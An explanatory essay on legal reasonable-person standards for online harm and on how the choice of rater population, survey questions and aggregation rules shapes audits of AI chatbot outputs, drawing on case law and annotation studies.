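The British government's draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 would have required the largest platforms to address legal content that posed a material risk of significant physical or psychological harm to "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". If the content was likely to affect a particular group, the platform would have had to imagine such an adult from that group, for example a Jewish adult when assessing antisemitic jokes. The government later dropped the idea of judging harm by an imagined adult.

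Graham Smith, a lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm (2021), objected that platforms would have to do "predictive policing". A court that considers how an imagined person would react has a particular message and context in front of it, but a platform would have to anticipate kinds of content, work out how an imaginary reader would react to each and probably write an algorithm to deal with them. An AI company that tests a model before release has the same difficulty, because it has to judge outputs before it knows who the users will be.

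The government removed the "adult of ordinary sensibilities" standard when it introduced the full bill in 2022, and later that year it dropped the duties on legal content harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest services to offer adults tools to filter certain kinds of legal content, such as abuse based on race or disability. Adults can so decide how much of this content to see, but the platform still decides what counts as abuse.

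For children, Parliament listed specific kinds of harmful content, including pornography and bullying, and added a general category for any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number of children" in the UK. In guidance published in 2025, Ofcom identified two such kinds: content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair.

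The general category depends on how many real children are harmed rather than on how an imagined child would react, and the two tests can give different answers. About 14 million children live in the UK. If a type of video seriously harmed one in a thousand of them, it would harm 14,000 children, even though a child of ordinary sensibilities would be unaffected. Carnegie UK Trust's *Does the Bill protect the most vulnerable?* argued that an "appreciable" number could be small, but noted that the government's explanatory notes excluded content that affects only one person or very few people. The trust asked for more guidance on the range in between.

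It is also hard to measure by survey how many children are seriously harmed by dangerous videos. If the rate were one in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 children would have about a 37 per cent chance of including none of those harmed, and it would be wrong to show children the videos to find out. Evidence from clinicians, bereaved families and children who have already seen such videos would probably be more useful than a panel of raters.

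### Reasonable people who can tell real from fake

Two American laws use a reasonable-person test to decide whether something artificial would pass for real. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, AI systems designed to meet people's social needs. The operator must clearly state that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person interacting with it "would be misled to believe" that it is. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not a reasonable person would be misled and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours.

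The EU's AI Act requires a provider to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, whereas California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. Suppose a survey finds that 20 per cent of a chatbot's adult users think they are writing to a human. The provider would need a notice in the EU, because the European Commission wants the exception to cover only cases with almost no doubt. In California, the operator could argue that no notice is needed because a reasonable person would be among the other 80 per cent.

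The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. An image counts as a forgery if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one. Auditors could test this fairly directly by asking raters to tell real pictures from fake ones, though they should use non-intimate pictures made with the same software.

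The test measures how realistic an image is, not how humiliating, so a crude fake may fall outside the definition even if it circulates at the victim's school and everybody there knows whom it shows. To judge how harmful such an image is, an auditor would have to consider the position of the person in the picture rather than the viewer's.

The table compares the figures in these laws.

| Law | Who is imagined | In whose position | With what knowledge |
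|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 7, intent | Ordinary reasonable person | An outside observer's | All evidence available to the decision-maker, after the Elston ruling |
| Australia, section 7, offence | Ordinary reasonable person | The targeted adult's | All the circumstances |
| Australia, class 1 material | Reasonable adult | A member of the public's | The material and its context |
| New Zealand, 2015 Act | Ordinary reasonable person | The victim's | Context, including the victim's characteristics |
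| UK, 2021 draft bill | Adult of ordinary sensibilities | A member of the affected group's, where there is one | Not specified |
| UK, 2023 Act, general category | Nobody; an appreciable number of real children | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Singapore, 2025 Act, harassment | Reasonable person | An observer's | Not specified |
| California, SB 243 | Reasonable person | A chatbot user's | Not specified |
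| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Reasonable person | A viewer's | The image as a whole |

### What people do with the word "reasonable"

All of these laws except the UK's 2023 Act assume that a decision-maker can work out what a reasonable or ordinary person would think. In Tobia's experiments, lay people's judgments of what is reasonable fell between the average and the ideal, but not always midway. For example, the delay before a trial that they considered reasonable was 70 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal.

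A survey of typical reactions would miss part of what people mean by "reasonable". An auditor could ask raters separately how most people would react, how people should react and what reaction would be reasonable. If the answers differed, the auditor would at least know that the verdict depended on which question was asked. An AI model trained to predict what people call reasonable would combine judgments about how people would react and how they should react, without separating the two.

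Tobia asked about quantities such as weeks and interest rates, and people may judge insults differently. The balance may also vary with the task. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), Christopher Jaeger had lay people judge whether defendants had been careless. Their judgments depended more on how many other people took a precaution than on whether it was worth its cost. If the same is true of online abuse, people who see slurs every day may come to regard them as reasonable because they are common. Regular users of a rough platform would then be lenient when rating a chatbot trained on its posts.

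### The reasonable woman

American courts have tried to correct for the possibility that the apparently neutral "reasonable person" is really a member of the majority. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), Kerry Ellison, who worked for the US tax authority in California, sued over the behaviour of a colleague, Sterling Gray. After she turned down his invitations, he frightened her by sending strange love notes, including a three-page letter while she was away on a training course. The trial court called his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and dismissed the case.

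The federal appeals court for the western states revived the case and held that courts should consider such conduct from the perspective of a reasonable woman. Judge Robert Beezer wrote that a sex-blind reasonable person standard "tends to be male-biased". Because women are much more often victims of rape and sexual assault, they have reason to worry about where a persistent admirer's behaviour might lead, while a man with no such experience might see only clumsy courtship. Employers still did not have to accommodate an unusually sensitive employee, because the woman's perspective had to be reasonable.

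Judge Albert Stephens dissented, preferring a gender-neutral standard that could take the victim's circumstances into account. The US Supreme Court later adopted a similar standard in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), a case about a man harassed by other men on an oil platform. The Court referred to a reasonable person "in the plaintiff's position", which is nearly the wording of Australia's offence test.

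Critics of the reasonable woman also doubted that women share one perspective. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment* (Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett, 2001) combined 62 studies and found that women saw more behaviour as harassment than men did, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve of the same width, the curves overlap by about 88 per cent. This difference can still decide a close case. If half of men would call an incident harassment, about 62 per cent of women would.

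Changing the instructions seems to matter less. *The Utility of the Reasonable Woman Legal Standard in Hostile Environment Sexual Harassment Cases* (Gutek and colleagues, 1999) reports several experiments in which telling people to think of a reasonable woman instead of a reasonable person had little effect on their judgments. *The Reasonable Woman Standard* (Perry, Kulik and Bourhis, 2004) examined federal trial court decisions and found only a weak relationship between following a reasonable-woman precedent and ruling for the plaintiff.

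People may already imagine a woman's reaction when the plaintiff is a woman, in which case the instruction adds nothing. Or they may be unable to imagine it well, and changing the noun in the instruction would not help. Both explanations suggest that an auditor who tells a general panel to rate outputs "as a disabled person would" should not expect ratings that resemble disabled people's own.

Disabled raters would provide better evidence of how things look to a disabled person, but some members of any group are unusually sensitive or indifferent. New Zealand and Australian law both exclude such reactions by using the standard of an ordinary reasonable person in the target's position. An auditor could approximate this standard by recruiting enough raters from the affected group and using their median rating, which a few extreme answers would barely change.

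## How far populations differ in what they judge harmful

Recruiting raters from an affected group or a particular country changes an audit's result only if those raters answer differently from other people. Researchers have tested this by asking people from different places to rate the same comments, conversations and images.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. In every country, severity ratings rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but people differed significantly on which content was worse. A platform could therefore expect users everywhere to judge a few kinds of content far worse than the rest, though they may differ on which kinds.

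A later method, from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a group has its own perspective by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. If agreement is 0.30 within the group and 0.20 with outsiders, the index is 1.5. A value near 1 means that membership makes little difference. To rule out chance, the method repeatedly shuffles the raters' demographic labels and recalculates the index.

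The study applied its index to two datasets. In DICES-350, 104 people in the US judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In D3, 4,309 people from eight regions of the world judged how offensive social media comments were. Some groups differed significantly from the rest, depending on the task. But an index like this can't easily separate overlapping traits. If most of a country's raters are young, their distinct perspective may come from their age rather than their country.

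### Eight datasets with raters from several cultures

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) make the fullest attempt to separate these traits in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched major conferences for safety datasets that report both the raters' demographics and where the raters come from. The search produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets qualified: DIVE, CulturalFrames, PRISM, DICES-990 (a larger relative of DICES-350), NLPositionality, D3, CREHate and Jiang and colleagues' survey.

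They grouped the raters using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and gay people. Countries with similar values and histories form a cultural zone, even if they are far apart. The Latin America zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

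Saakyan and colleagues then split each rating into four parts:

*rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder*

A multilevel model estimates these parts together from all the ratings. The researchers first added each rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and then the rater's cultural zone. They tested whether each addition improved the model's fit more than chance would. The last column of the table gives the share of the remaining differences in strictness that cultural zone explained once the model included demographics.

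| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Items | Raters' origins | Who rated each item | Explained by zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 1,000 | 50 countries of birth; all lived in the UK or US | A mixed panel | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | About 3,500 | 10 countries | People from one culture | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | About 7,500 | 69 countries of birth | One person | 1.1% |
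| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 990 | US and India | People from both countries | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 299 | 16 countries | A mixed panel | 2.1% (not significant) |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 4,554 | 21 countries | People from several countries | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,039 | 1,580 | 5 countries | People from several countries | 1.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 66 | 8 countries | People from several countries | 3.2% |

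Adding cultural zone significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where 97 per cent of the raters came from a single zone, and DIVE. DIVE's raters all lived in two Western countries, and their country of birth may have added little information beyond their ethnicity.

CulturalFrames and PRISM are weaker evidence than the other four datasets. In CulturalFrames, people from each culture rated their own set of images, so the large effect may partly reflect differences between the images. In PRISM, each person rated conversations that nobody else saw. In the other four, people from different countries rated the same items, and cultural zone mattered in all of them. This is good evidence that the effect is real, though on average cultural zone explained only about 4 per cent of the differences in strictness.

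Zones are also crude. CREHate's raters came from Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa, and the model put the last two in one zone, "West & South Asia". Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that such groupings oversimplify culture and hide differences within countries.

### Most differences are between individuals

Across all eight datasets, accounting for cultural zone reduced the variance in raters' general strictness by an average of 4.6 per cent. About 95 per cent of that variance remained between people of the same zone, age group, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

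On D3's scale from 0 to 4, raters in the African-Islamic zone averaged 0.30 points higher than those in English-speaking countries, while raters in the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan, averaged 0.19 points lower. The gap between these two extremes is 0.49 points. Within a zone, the standard deviation between individuals was about 0.64 points. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than a random rater from the Confucian zone about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the zones did not differ.

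A single rater from each country would therefore be a very unreliable guide to national differences. In a large panel's average, individual differences mostly cancel out, but a half-point gap between populations remains. A zone effect that explains only 5 per cent of the variance between raters could thus determine whether a system passes or fails an audit.

Demographic differences don't always carry over from one culture to another. In D3, women in English-speaking countries rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points lower than men did. Saakyan and colleagues found significant interactions of this kind only in D3, but it was the largest dataset and the only one with raters balanced by age and gender within each zone. Auditors should therefore hesitate to use a gender gap measured in Chicago to adjust a panel in Seoul.

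The 5 per cent figure leaves out differences in how zones react to particular items, because the model gives each zone a single adjustment that raises or lowers all its ratings equally. If one zone were stricter about insults to religion but more lenient about insults to women, the two tendencies could cancel out, and the model would then show no difference. Such reactions are counted in the remainder, along with inattention and chance. In D3 the remainder makes up 56 per cent of the total variance, compared with 22 per cent for general differences between raters.

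### People differ by type of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, studied how people within the US react to particular kinds of harm. They asked 100 raters to judge the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, so the raters probably disagreed more than they would about ordinary requests.

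The content of the requests explained about 27 per cent of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 per cent on their own, and about 7 per cent when the statistical model also included combinations of traits. Raters gave higher ratings to requests linked to child harm, self-harm or crime, and tended to give lower ratings to those linked to psychological or social harm.

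Raters who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more often, gave higher harm ratings. This is some evidence against the possibility, raised in the previous section, that people who see slurs every day come to tolerate them. However, the raters were judging requests to an AI system, not slurs on a platform they use.

Raters' traits also changed how strongly they reacted to particular harms. Raters who leaned towards power and authority, and away from universal concern for others, reacted more strongly to sexual content but less strongly to child harm and unfairness. Race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected how much a link to child harm raised a rating. An auditor could not correct for these differences by adjusting each group's ratings by a fixed amount, because the same group may be stricter about one harm and more lenient about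 another.

Li and colleagues describe these interactions as small. The data also come from only 100 raters, however many ratings each gave, so any one combination of traits may describe only a handful of people. It would be unwise to design a panel around one of these coefficients before someone has replicated it in a larger sample.

### Items that only one quadrant finds harmful

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for cross-cultural disagreement on individual items. They grouped raters by the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which are larger than the cultural zones, so that each item had enough raters from each group. They wanted to find items that most people in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. A panel without raters from that quadrant would wrongly judge such an item safe for people there.

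The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the raters in each quadrant who judged the item and those who called it unsafe. A quadrant must have at least three raters, and they must not all belong to the same gender, age group or, in some datasets, ethnicity.
2. Estimate the probability that a majority of the whole quadrant would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every possible percentage as equally likely before seeing the ratings.
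3. Multiply the probability for one quadrant by the probabilities that each of the others has no such majority. If the resulting sensitivity score exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item counts as culturally sensitive.

One comment in D3 begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with secular and self-expression values found it harmful, but all five from countries with traditional and self-expression values did.

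With zero of eight raters in the first quadrant judging the comment harmful, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, that a majority of that quadrant would find it harmful. With five of five in the second quadrant, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984. If only these two quadrants have enough raters, the sensitivity score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

A split this clear is very rare. Of the 4,453 items in D3 that Saakyan and colleagues could score, only about three scored above 0.95. Most of the items they flagged were much closer to the threshold. For example, an item would score about 0.64 if two of three raters in one quadrant called it unsafe and none of the three raters in another did.

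In the six datasets that allowed this comparison, the method flagged an average of 10.5 per cent of items. Rates ranged from 3 per cent in Jiang and colleagues' survey to 13.9 per cent in DIVE, although NLPositionality contributed only nine items. The average fell to 3.4 per cent when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.7, and to 0.4 per cent when it was raised to 0.9.

Chance probably accounts for part of the 10 per cent. If 40 per cent of people in each of two quadrants would call an item unsafe, and eight raters from each quadrant judge it, the method will flag the item about 21 per cent of the time because one panel happened to include more people who object. A threshold of 0.7 would reduce this to about 6 per cent. The method rarely makes this mistake about items that nearly everyone would rate the same way, so the number of false alarms depends on how many items are contested.

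The method also misses some disagreements. It doesn't count items that two quadrants find harmful and two do not. Several datasets also had no raters from one or two quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate. A regulator could reasonably conclude that cultures disagree about a minority of items, perhaps several per cent, but not that exactly one in ten needs special treatment.

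About half of the flagged items were judged harmful only by raters from countries with traditional and survival values. A panel recruited entirely in secular countries with self-expression values would probably have cleared most of these items. But raters from those secular countries were also the only ones to object to 126 items in D3, so they were not simply more lenient.

### Real disagreement and use of the scale

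When raters used a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer, Saakyan and colleagues generally counted every rating above 0 as "unsafe". This makes the result sensitive to how people use the bottom of the scale. Raters in two countries might rank ten chatbot answers in the same order, but if those in the first country gave harmless answers a 0 and those in the second gave them a 1 out of caution, all ten would count as unsafe in the second country. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, this rule would have made every item unsafe, so Saakyan and colleagues raised the cut-off to 3, which meant "very upsetting".

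Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures that help to separate use of the scale from disagreement about harm. Both compare a group's scores with a reference, which can be the verdicts of trained experts or those of all the other raters:

- **Ordering** measures whether each higher score from the group means that the reference is more likely to consider an item unsafe.
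- **Discrimination** measures whether the group gives higher scores to items that the reference considers unsafe than to items it considers safe.

A group can tell clearly safe images from clearly unsafe ones even if the middle of its scale doesn't track severity as experts see it. Suppose experts consider unsafe almost none of the images that the group scores 0, half of those at each score from 1 to 3, and almost all of those it scores 4. The group's scores then separate the clear cases, but the difference between a 1 and a 3 contains no information about how severe the experts would consider an image.

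A similar pattern appeared in DIVE, the set of image ratings that Wang and colleagues also studied. Measured against the experts, Latino and East Asian raters scored lowest on ordering but about as well as others on discrimination. An auditor could therefore rely on these raters to separate harmful images from harmless ones, but should be careful about treating a rating of 3 from them as worse than a 2.

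Black raters showed a different pattern. They had the lowest results on both measures when Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference, but not when they used the experts. Differences in how raters used the scale cannot easily explain this, because both comparisons used the same ratings. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not reflect severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, whereas the experts' guidelines may have covered the violations that affect those groups.

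This makes it risky to remove "unreliable" raters from a panel. An auditor who measured reliability by agreement with the crowd could first remove the people whose views the panel was meant to include. Mishra and colleagues warn against excluding groups with low results and propose choosing the most responsive raters within every group. This would still favour the members of each group who agree most with the reference, so an auditor would have to justify the reference first.

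### What raters were reacting to

Some raters disagree because they are answering different questions. The raters in Wang and colleagues' study also left 5,372 comments on the images in DIVE. They were asked to judge the images, but some also judged the text prompts that had produced them. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. Others reacted to poor image quality. One rater saw a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different image as harmless.

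An auditor who saw only the scores could mistake such differences for differences in values. Raters' comments can help explain the scores, but a third of the raters left none.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether groups differ because people react more strongly to images of people like themselves. Women's ratings of harm to themselves and to others were closer together than men's. This difference hardly changed when the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related images. Leaving out 200 images related to race or nationality also hardly changed the difference between White and other raters. If this holds more widely, auditors can't use women raters only for content about women and rely on men's ratings for everything else.

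The comments also suggested that moral concerns influence ratings. Comments about care for others, or about "purity" (a concern linked to disgust), tended to come with higher harm ratings and more disagreement. But the researchers used GPT-4o to identify these concerns. When tested on texts that people had already labelled, it found only 20 per cent of those about purity, and 31 per cent of the purity labels it applied were correct. The result for purity is therefore much less certain than the raw ratings.

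### Local knowledge and simulated raters

People may also rate an item differently because only some of them know what it means. Someone who doesn't know a slur may rate it as harmless, then change their mind once a native speaker explains it. An explanation probably won't change the rating of someone who understands an insult to the Catholic Church but thinks the Church deserves it.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harms that are hard to recognize without local knowledge. It contains 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing an ordinary-looking scene that has a harmful meaning in one of six regions, such as a scene with a gesture that is an insult there. It also includes 2,648 comparison prompts whose harm is clear without local knowledge.

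A single AI model, not human raters, scored every prompt in the main comparison from 0 to 10, first in the role of a cultural anthropologist from each region and then without a role. The culture-specific prompts averaged 7.74 when the model played an anthropologist from the relevant region and 6.92 when it had no role. For the comparison prompts, the difference was only −0.02.

Native speakers confirmed that each culture-specific prompt was harmful in its region, which supports the content of the dataset, but they did not produce the scores. The gap of 0.82 points measures how an AI model responds to different instructions, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the difference in opinion between, say, South Asians and Europeans.

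The simulation gives some support for the idea that knowledge matters. When the model played the East Asian anthropologist with information about East Asia, it gave the East Asian prompts an average of 7.67. The average was 7.45 without that information and 7.16 with information about Europe instead.

An auditor could run a similar test with people. Raters from outside a region would score an item, read a short explanation of what it means there, and score it again. If their second scores matched those of local raters, the original difference would have come mostly from a lack of local knowledge, which a written guide might be enough to correct. If the gap remained, the two groups would probably disagree about the harm itself.

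## From a population to a verdict: sampling, questions and aggregation

An auditor has to make seven choices to get from a population to a verdict. The table illustrates them for a chatbot with 80 per cent of its users in country A and 20 per cent in country B.

| Choice | What the auditor decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whose judgments the result should represent | Adults in A and B who used the chatbot in the past three months |
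| Sampling frame | The list or source from which to draw raters | Account holders who have agreed to take part in research |
| Strata | Which groups to sample separately | Each country, and age groups within it |
| Raters per item | How many people judge each output | 50 from each country |
| Question | What the raters have to judge | "Does this insult you?" |
| Aggregation rule | How to combine the answers | Each country's percentage, weighted by its share of users |
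| Threshold | When the combined result counts as harmful | At 50 per cent or more |

The sampling frame in this example already does not fully represent the target population, because people who agree to take part in research may differ from those who don't.

### Surveys of the wrong people

American courts have long experience with this problem because companies use surveys as evidence in trademark and false-advertising cases. A company might survey shoppers to show that a rival's packaging confuses them. Lawyers call the target population the survey's "universe". *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, advises courts to give a survey less weight if its universe is defective, and to exclude it if the respondents do not substantially reflect the relevant population.

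*Kwan v. Foray* (2014) concerned claims about software that police departments use for digital evidence. The survey should have covered potential buyers of the software in law enforcement, but it covered people who used photographs in their police work and had no influence on the purchase. In a 2004 case between the restaurant chains Hooters and Winghouse, the survey included no women, although women made up nearly a third of Hooters' customers. The court called this "a patently flawed methodology".

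Leaving people out of a survey is especially damaging when nobody can tell how they would have answered. In *Brooks Shoe v. Suave Shoe* (1981), the survey covered runners and spectators at running events, who probably knew more about shoe designs than other buyers. The survey would therefore have overstated how many buyers recognised the disputed design, by an unknown amount. An AI company that recruits raters from its own fan forum would have a similar problem.

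Including too many people in a survey is usually easier to fix than including too few. If a survey of all adults records who uses the chatbot, the auditor can analyse the users separately. Without that information, the survey may be of little use. In *Leelanau Wine Cellars v. Black & Red* (2007), an appeals court agreed that a survey of too broad a population deserved little weight.

The right population to survey depends on the legal question. The survey in *Warner Bros. v. Gay Toys* (1981) questioned the children who used the toys instead of the parents who bought them, which was a mistake in a trademark case. But an auditor who wanted to know whether a talking toy frightens children would be right to ask children.

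The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has a rule for choosing the relevant population. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception*, it normally considers how a practice would affect a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group, the agency takes the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. For example, when an advertisement promotes a cure to terminally ill people, the agency considers its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

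An auditor who applied this rule to a chatbot that sells supplements to cancer patients would recruit a panel of cancer patients. If the same chatbot also advised pharmacists, the auditor would need a second panel for that advice, because an average of the two panels' judgments would not represent either group.

### From the target population to real raters

Few auditors will have a complete list of the people they want to represent. Diamond and colleagues expect a survey report to describe the target population, the sampling frame and the difference between them, and to evaluate the likely consequences of that difference. An auditor who drew raters from registered account holders would therefore have to consider how people who use the chatbot without an account might answer.

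In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This lets researchers calculate how far the result is likely to be from the one they would get by asking everyone. Most consumer surveys in US trademark and false-advertising cases instead use people who have signed up to answer surveys for pay. The survey company can match the panel to the population on age, gender and income, but the 60-year-olds who sign up may still differ from those who don't.

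Diamond and colleagues consider such panels generally good enough for experiments. If an advertisement confuses 40 per cent of one randomly chosen half of a panel, and a control advertisement confuses 20 per cent of the other half, the difference is probably informative even if the panel is unusual. The panels are weaker evidence of exactly what percentage of a population holds a view. An audit that compares two versions of a chatbot resembles the experiment. Checking a harm rate against a legal limit requires the exact percentage, so an audit that does this should meet a higher standard.

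Crowdwork websites, where many AI researchers find raters, add further problems. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are disproportionately young and white. Researchers also often set no limit on how many items one person may rate, so a dataset can mostly reflect its busiest raters. An auditor can fix this with a cap, but correcting the demographic skew requires recruiting elsewhere or giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

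### What the auditor asks

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about Irish Travellers, and a rater from the majority population answers three questions about it. The rater says that the joke doesn't offend them, that it probably wouldn't offend most people where they live, and that it would offend an Irish Traveller. All three answers can be honest, but each is relevant to a different legal standard.

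The first question measures how many people react badly. It suits rules that depend on actual reactions, such as the British test of harm to "an appreciable number of children", although few of those rules concern offence alone. The second asks the rater to estimate community standards, as an American jury does in an obscenity case. The third comes closest to the offence test in Australia's Online Safety Act, which puts an ordinary reasonable person in the target's position. "Reasonable" also refers partly to how people *should* react, which none of these questions measures.

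The third question requires people to judge on behalf of others. When raters predict the answers of a group they do not belong to, researchers call it vicarious annotation. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* that if one group can reliably predict another's answers, researchers can recruit fewer people from the second group. If no group can, they have to recruit from all of them.

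They tested this with comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and Independents rated how offensive they found the comments, then predicted how the other groups would rate them. The researchers compared the predictions with those groups' actual ratings, using a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Independents predicted Republicans' ratings better than Democrats did (0.163 versus 0.127), and Democrats' ratings better than Republicans did (0.183 versus 0.140).

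All of these scores are low, but group members also disagreed among themselves. Republicans' ratings agreed with each other at only 0.139, so Independents predicted a Republican's ratings about as well as another Republican's ratings would. The differences are small and come from one set of American political comments. Still, they suggest that a group's opponents are poor stand-ins for it. An auditor who wants to use vicarious ratings could first compare them with ratings from a small sample of the group.

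The auditor must also decide whether to ask raters about facts or about a rule. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Balagopalan and others in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had the features the rule described, perhaps because they hesitated to penalise someone. Similarly, raters may find fewer violations when asked "does this break the harassment policy?" than when asked "does this mock the user's disability?" A company and its auditor could therefore report different harm rates for the same outputs simply because they asked different questions.

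### Ambiguous and vague instructions

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two faults in instructions. An ambiguous instruction has more than one reasonable interpretation, as when a rater must judge whether "Cheesehead" is derogatory without knowing whether the speaker is American or Dutch. A vague instruction does not make clear where to draw the line, so two raters can agree that a remark is mildly rude and still disagree about whether it is "derogatory". An auditor can reduce ambiguity by describing the user and the conversation. Examples on either side of the line would help more with vagueness, though whoever chooses them also decides part of the verdict.

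Some items will still have more than one correct answer. Guerdan and colleagues used artificial data to show that treating a single answer as correct understates the performance of an AI model that labels text, and that the error grows with the number of such items. They propose reporting a range for the model's performance instead of one figure. One way to calculate the range is to separate disputed items from clear ones, for example by how much the raters agree.

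An auditor could do the same with a harm rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are insulting on any reasonable reading and another 50 are insulting on only some readings. The harm rate is then between 3 and 8 per cent. The system passes on every reading if the legal limit is 10 per cent and fails on every reading if it is 2 per cent. The regulator needs to choose between the readings only if the limit falls inside the range.

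### One output, three verdicts

The chatbot from the start of this section, with 80 per cent of its users in A and 20 per cent in B, makes a joke about a religious custom. Among its users, 20 per cent of those in A and 70 per cent of those in B judge the joke harmful. For now, suppose that the auditor knows these percentages exactly. The verdict still depends on how the auditor combines them:

- **Weighting by users.** The result is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 per cent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen user would object.
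- **Weighting countries equally.** The result is (20 + 70) / 2 = 45 per cent. Each user in B now counts four times as much as each user in A.
- **Any national majority.** The joke is harmful because 70 per cent of users in B object, regardless of how many users A has.

At a threshold of 50 per cent, the first two rules clear the joke and the third flags it. If the auditor lowers the threshold to 40 per cent, equal weighting also flags it, but weighting by users still clears it.

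A threshold below half is not unusual in consumer law. The FTC's policy treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The FTC will not act on a misunderstanding confined to an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience, such as the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The policy does not put a number on "significant". If 25 per cent counts as significant, all three rules flag the joke.

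Weighting by all of a system's users may also misrepresent the people who see a particular output. The chatbot might make this joke mainly in the language of B. If 90 per cent of the people who see it live in B, weighting by exposure gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 70 = 65 per cent, so the joke counts as harmful under majority rule. An auditor with access to usage records could calculate separate weights for each type of output.

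The overall harm rate depends on the same choices. Suppose a test contains 1,000 jokes that all divide users in this way. If the auditor weights by users and applies the 50 per cent threshold to each joke, none counts as harmful and the harm rate is zero. Yet a user who read all 1,000 would, on average, object to 300. An auditor who reported both figures would show the regulator that a large minority objected even though the harm rate was zero.

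### How many raters each output needs

The auditor has to estimate these percentages from a sample. If 7 of 10 randomly chosen raters in B call the joke harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated surveys. Because this interval includes figures below 50 per cent, ten raters are too few to establish that a majority in B objects. If 70 of 100 raters object, the interval runs from about 60 to 78 per cent, which is enough to establish a majority.

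A panel of 100 that mirrors the chatbot's users would include only 20 people from B. If 14 of them objected, the interval would run from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the auditor still could not be confident that most people in B would object. If the panel instead had 50 raters from each country and 35 of those from B objected, the interval would narrow to about 56 to 81 per cent.

The auditor would then have to weight the answers by each country's share of users to get the overall figure. In *Fish v. Kobach* (2018), a US federal court excluded a survey meant to represent eligible voters in Kansas, partly because the expert had not weighted the answers by education and income. Splitting the panel equally also increases the overall figure's margin of error from about 8 to about 9 percentage points, which seems worth accepting for a usable result in B.

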